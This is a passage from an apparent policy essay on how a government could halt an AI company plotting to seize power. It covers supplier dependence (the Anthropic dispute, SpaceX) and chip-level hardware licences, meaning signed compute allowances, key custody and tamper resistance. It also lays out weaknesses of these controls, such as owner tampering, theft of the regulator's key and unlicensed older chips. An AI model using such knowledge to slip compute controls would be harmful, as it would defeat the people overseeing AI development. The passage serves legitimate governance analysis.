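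So up to a third of the work still ran on Anthropic's models after about three months, although the department wanted to leave and had the president's support. If the remaining share kept shrinking at the same percentage rate, it would reach 5% after about eight months in all. The last part might take longer, because agencies tend to move the easy work first. Until then, a government that shut the company down would also damage its own operations.

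The quarrel also shows that a government can break with an important supplier if it has others. OpenAI signed a contract for classified systems the day after the government's talks with Anthropic failed. A company planning to seize power would be in a much stronger position if its models were far better than everyone else's, because the government would have no good replacement.

Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX was in roughly that position in 2025. During a public argument in June, President Trump threatened to cancel Musk's government contracts. Musk replied that SpaceX would retire the spacecraft that carries NASA's astronauts to the International Space Station, but withdrew the threat within hours. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the following month that officials had reviewed the contracts and found most of them too important to the Pentagon and NASA to cancel. Such a supplier can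 also limit a military operation, as Musk did in 2022 when he refused Ukraine's request to extend his Starlink satellite service to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet.

Dependence may also have shortened the June suspension. The first organisations to regain access to Mythos 5 were American operators and defenders of critical infrastructure, which suggests officials wanted the model for defence. Rozenshtein adds that the government had an economic reason to settle quickly, because a long ban could have reduced confidence in the whole American AI industry.

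### How a hardware licence works

A hardware licence would let the government stop a company without its obedience and without sending anyone to the site. The chip checks for itself whether it has permission to run. Engineers have proposed several designs, most of which work roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer builds two things into each chip: a unique identity, and a public key that belongs to the regulator.
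2. The chip counts the operations it performs and compares the total with the allowance in its current licence.
3. Before the allowance runs out, the chip generates a random number, and its owner sends the number and the chip's identity to the regulator.
4. If the regulator approves, it writes a new licence that contains the identity, the random number and a new allowance. It signs the licence with a private key that only it holds.
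5. The chip uses the public key to check the signature. Because the licence contains the number the chip has just generated, an old licence or one for a different chip fails the check.
6. If no valid licence arrives, the chip stops, slows down or refuses to exchange data with other chips.

A digital signature makes this possible. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed a message, but nobody can produce a valid signature without the private key. The chip doesn't need an internet connection, since its owner could bring the licence on a disk.

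The regulator's main choice is how long a licence lasts. The table shows the worst case, in which officials grant a licence and immediately decide not to renew it. It uses the same cluster of 100,000 chips at 40% utilisation.

| Length of licence | Compute left after a refusal | Renewals per second for a million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 12 |
| 7 days | 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.7 |
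| 30 days | 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP | 0.4 |
| 90 days | 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP | 0.1 |

After the refusal, the company could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP on a 30-day licence, but less than a twentieth of that on a one-day licence. The volume of renewals would be manageable, because an ordinary server can sign thousands of messages per second. But with one-day licences, a failure at the regulator that took longer than a day to fix would shut down every licensed chip in the country.

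### Reaching models that already exist

A hardware licence could stop inference as well as training, because the chip counts operations whatever their purpose. A company would therefore need permission to keep running a model it had trained years before. No other form of training veto covers models that have already been trained, which is the largest gap in the idea. The regulator could also reduce a company's capacity without shutting it down. If it renewed the licences of only one chip in ten, a cluster that ran 42,000 copies of a model could run 4,200.

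A narrower licence could restrict only training. Large training runs need thousands of chips to exchange data quickly, whereas a copy of a model can answer customers on a small group of chips. A chip without a training licence might therefore communicate at full speed only with a few fixed neighbours. The company could keep serving its customers, which would make officials more willing to refuse a licence. But it could also keep using its existing models for hacking or political strategy.

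### What hardware licences would need

The chips would sit in the company's own buildings, where its engineers could examine them at leisure. The mechanism therefore has to resist tampering by the chips' owner, which is harder than keeping out a remote hacker. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), James Petrie proposes putting thousands of independent security blocks in each chip, all of which check the licence. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), by Petrie and three colleagues, proposes a processor that monitors the chip and a sealed enclosure that protects both from interference. Inspectors would probably still have to visit and look for damage.

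Companies would also have to replace the chips they already own, or leave them outside the system. If the industry's computing power kept growing 2.6 times a year and every new chip required a licence, unlicensed chips would provide 38% of the total computing power after one year, 15% after two and 6% after three. Even a small share matters if a single company holds it, because a million of today's chips could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about three days.

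Petrie suggested a quicker route in a 2024 paper on enforcing chip export controls. Manufacturers might be able to add licensing to some existing chips within a year by updating their firmware, the basic software built into a device. Public documents suggest that Nvidia's H100 already has the necessary security features. Petrie concedes that this version would not withstand physical attacks, though an attacker might find it hard to repeat them reliably on thousands of chips.

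The regulator's private key would need at least as much protection as the chips. Anyone who stole it could license a forbidden run, and anyone who destroyed it could eventually stop every chip. To reduce both risks, several organisations could hold separate keys, as in the scheme Sastry and colleagues sketched, but with chips that accept signatures from any three of, say, five. If a company had an independent 10% chance of corrupting each keyholder, it would have less than a 1% chance of corrupting three. In practice the chances would not be independent, because a company that has won over one government department may find the next easier to win over.

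The internet already depends on an arrangement like this. The organisation that manages the master key for the internet's address system requires at least three of seven trusted volunteers to attend a ceremony whenever staff use the key. In February 2020 a faulty lock on a safe delayed the ceremony by several days, but nobody online noticed because the organisers had left plenty of time. A regulator that issued one-day licences would not have that much time.

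Some of the largest AI companies also design their own chips. Google trains its models on processors it develops itself, so Google's own engineers would design the licence mechanism meant to control the company's use of those chips. An outside body would have to check the design, and then check that the factory had followed it.

### How far the technology has come

The technologies needed exist separately, but nobody appears to sell a frontier AI chip that stops working unless a government permits it to run. From 2023 Intel sold server processors with extra features that customers could unlock by buying a licence, which showed that chips can check licences on a commercial scale. But a customer who cheated would have gained only some faster processing, so the system did not have to withstand a company with billions of dollars and a plan to seize power.

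For AI chips, work has concentrated on monitoring. In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software that lets data centre operators check where their chips are and how they are performing, but doesn't switch anything off. The more ambitious designs by Petrie and colleagues are still at the research and early prototype stage, and a new chip normally takes several years to go from design to mass production. A government that decided in December 2026 to require hardware licences could therefore hardly rely on them for the next generation of models.

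Nvidia also opposes the idea. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025), it argued that a built-in way to disable chips would help hackers and hostile governments. Nvidia has a commercial interest in selling chips that foreign buyers trust, but the concern is sound. A flaw in the mechanism could let an attacker shut down hospitals, banks and military systems at once, and the damage would grow as those institutions use more AI.

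The same dependence would make officials reluctant to use even a mechanism that worked perfectly. Letting a company's licences lapse would stop its secret project, but also the work of every customer on the same chips. If those customers included the air force and the tax office, the government would be shutting down some of its own operations. Officials could refuse more easily if every ministry had a second supplier ready and had practised switching to it.
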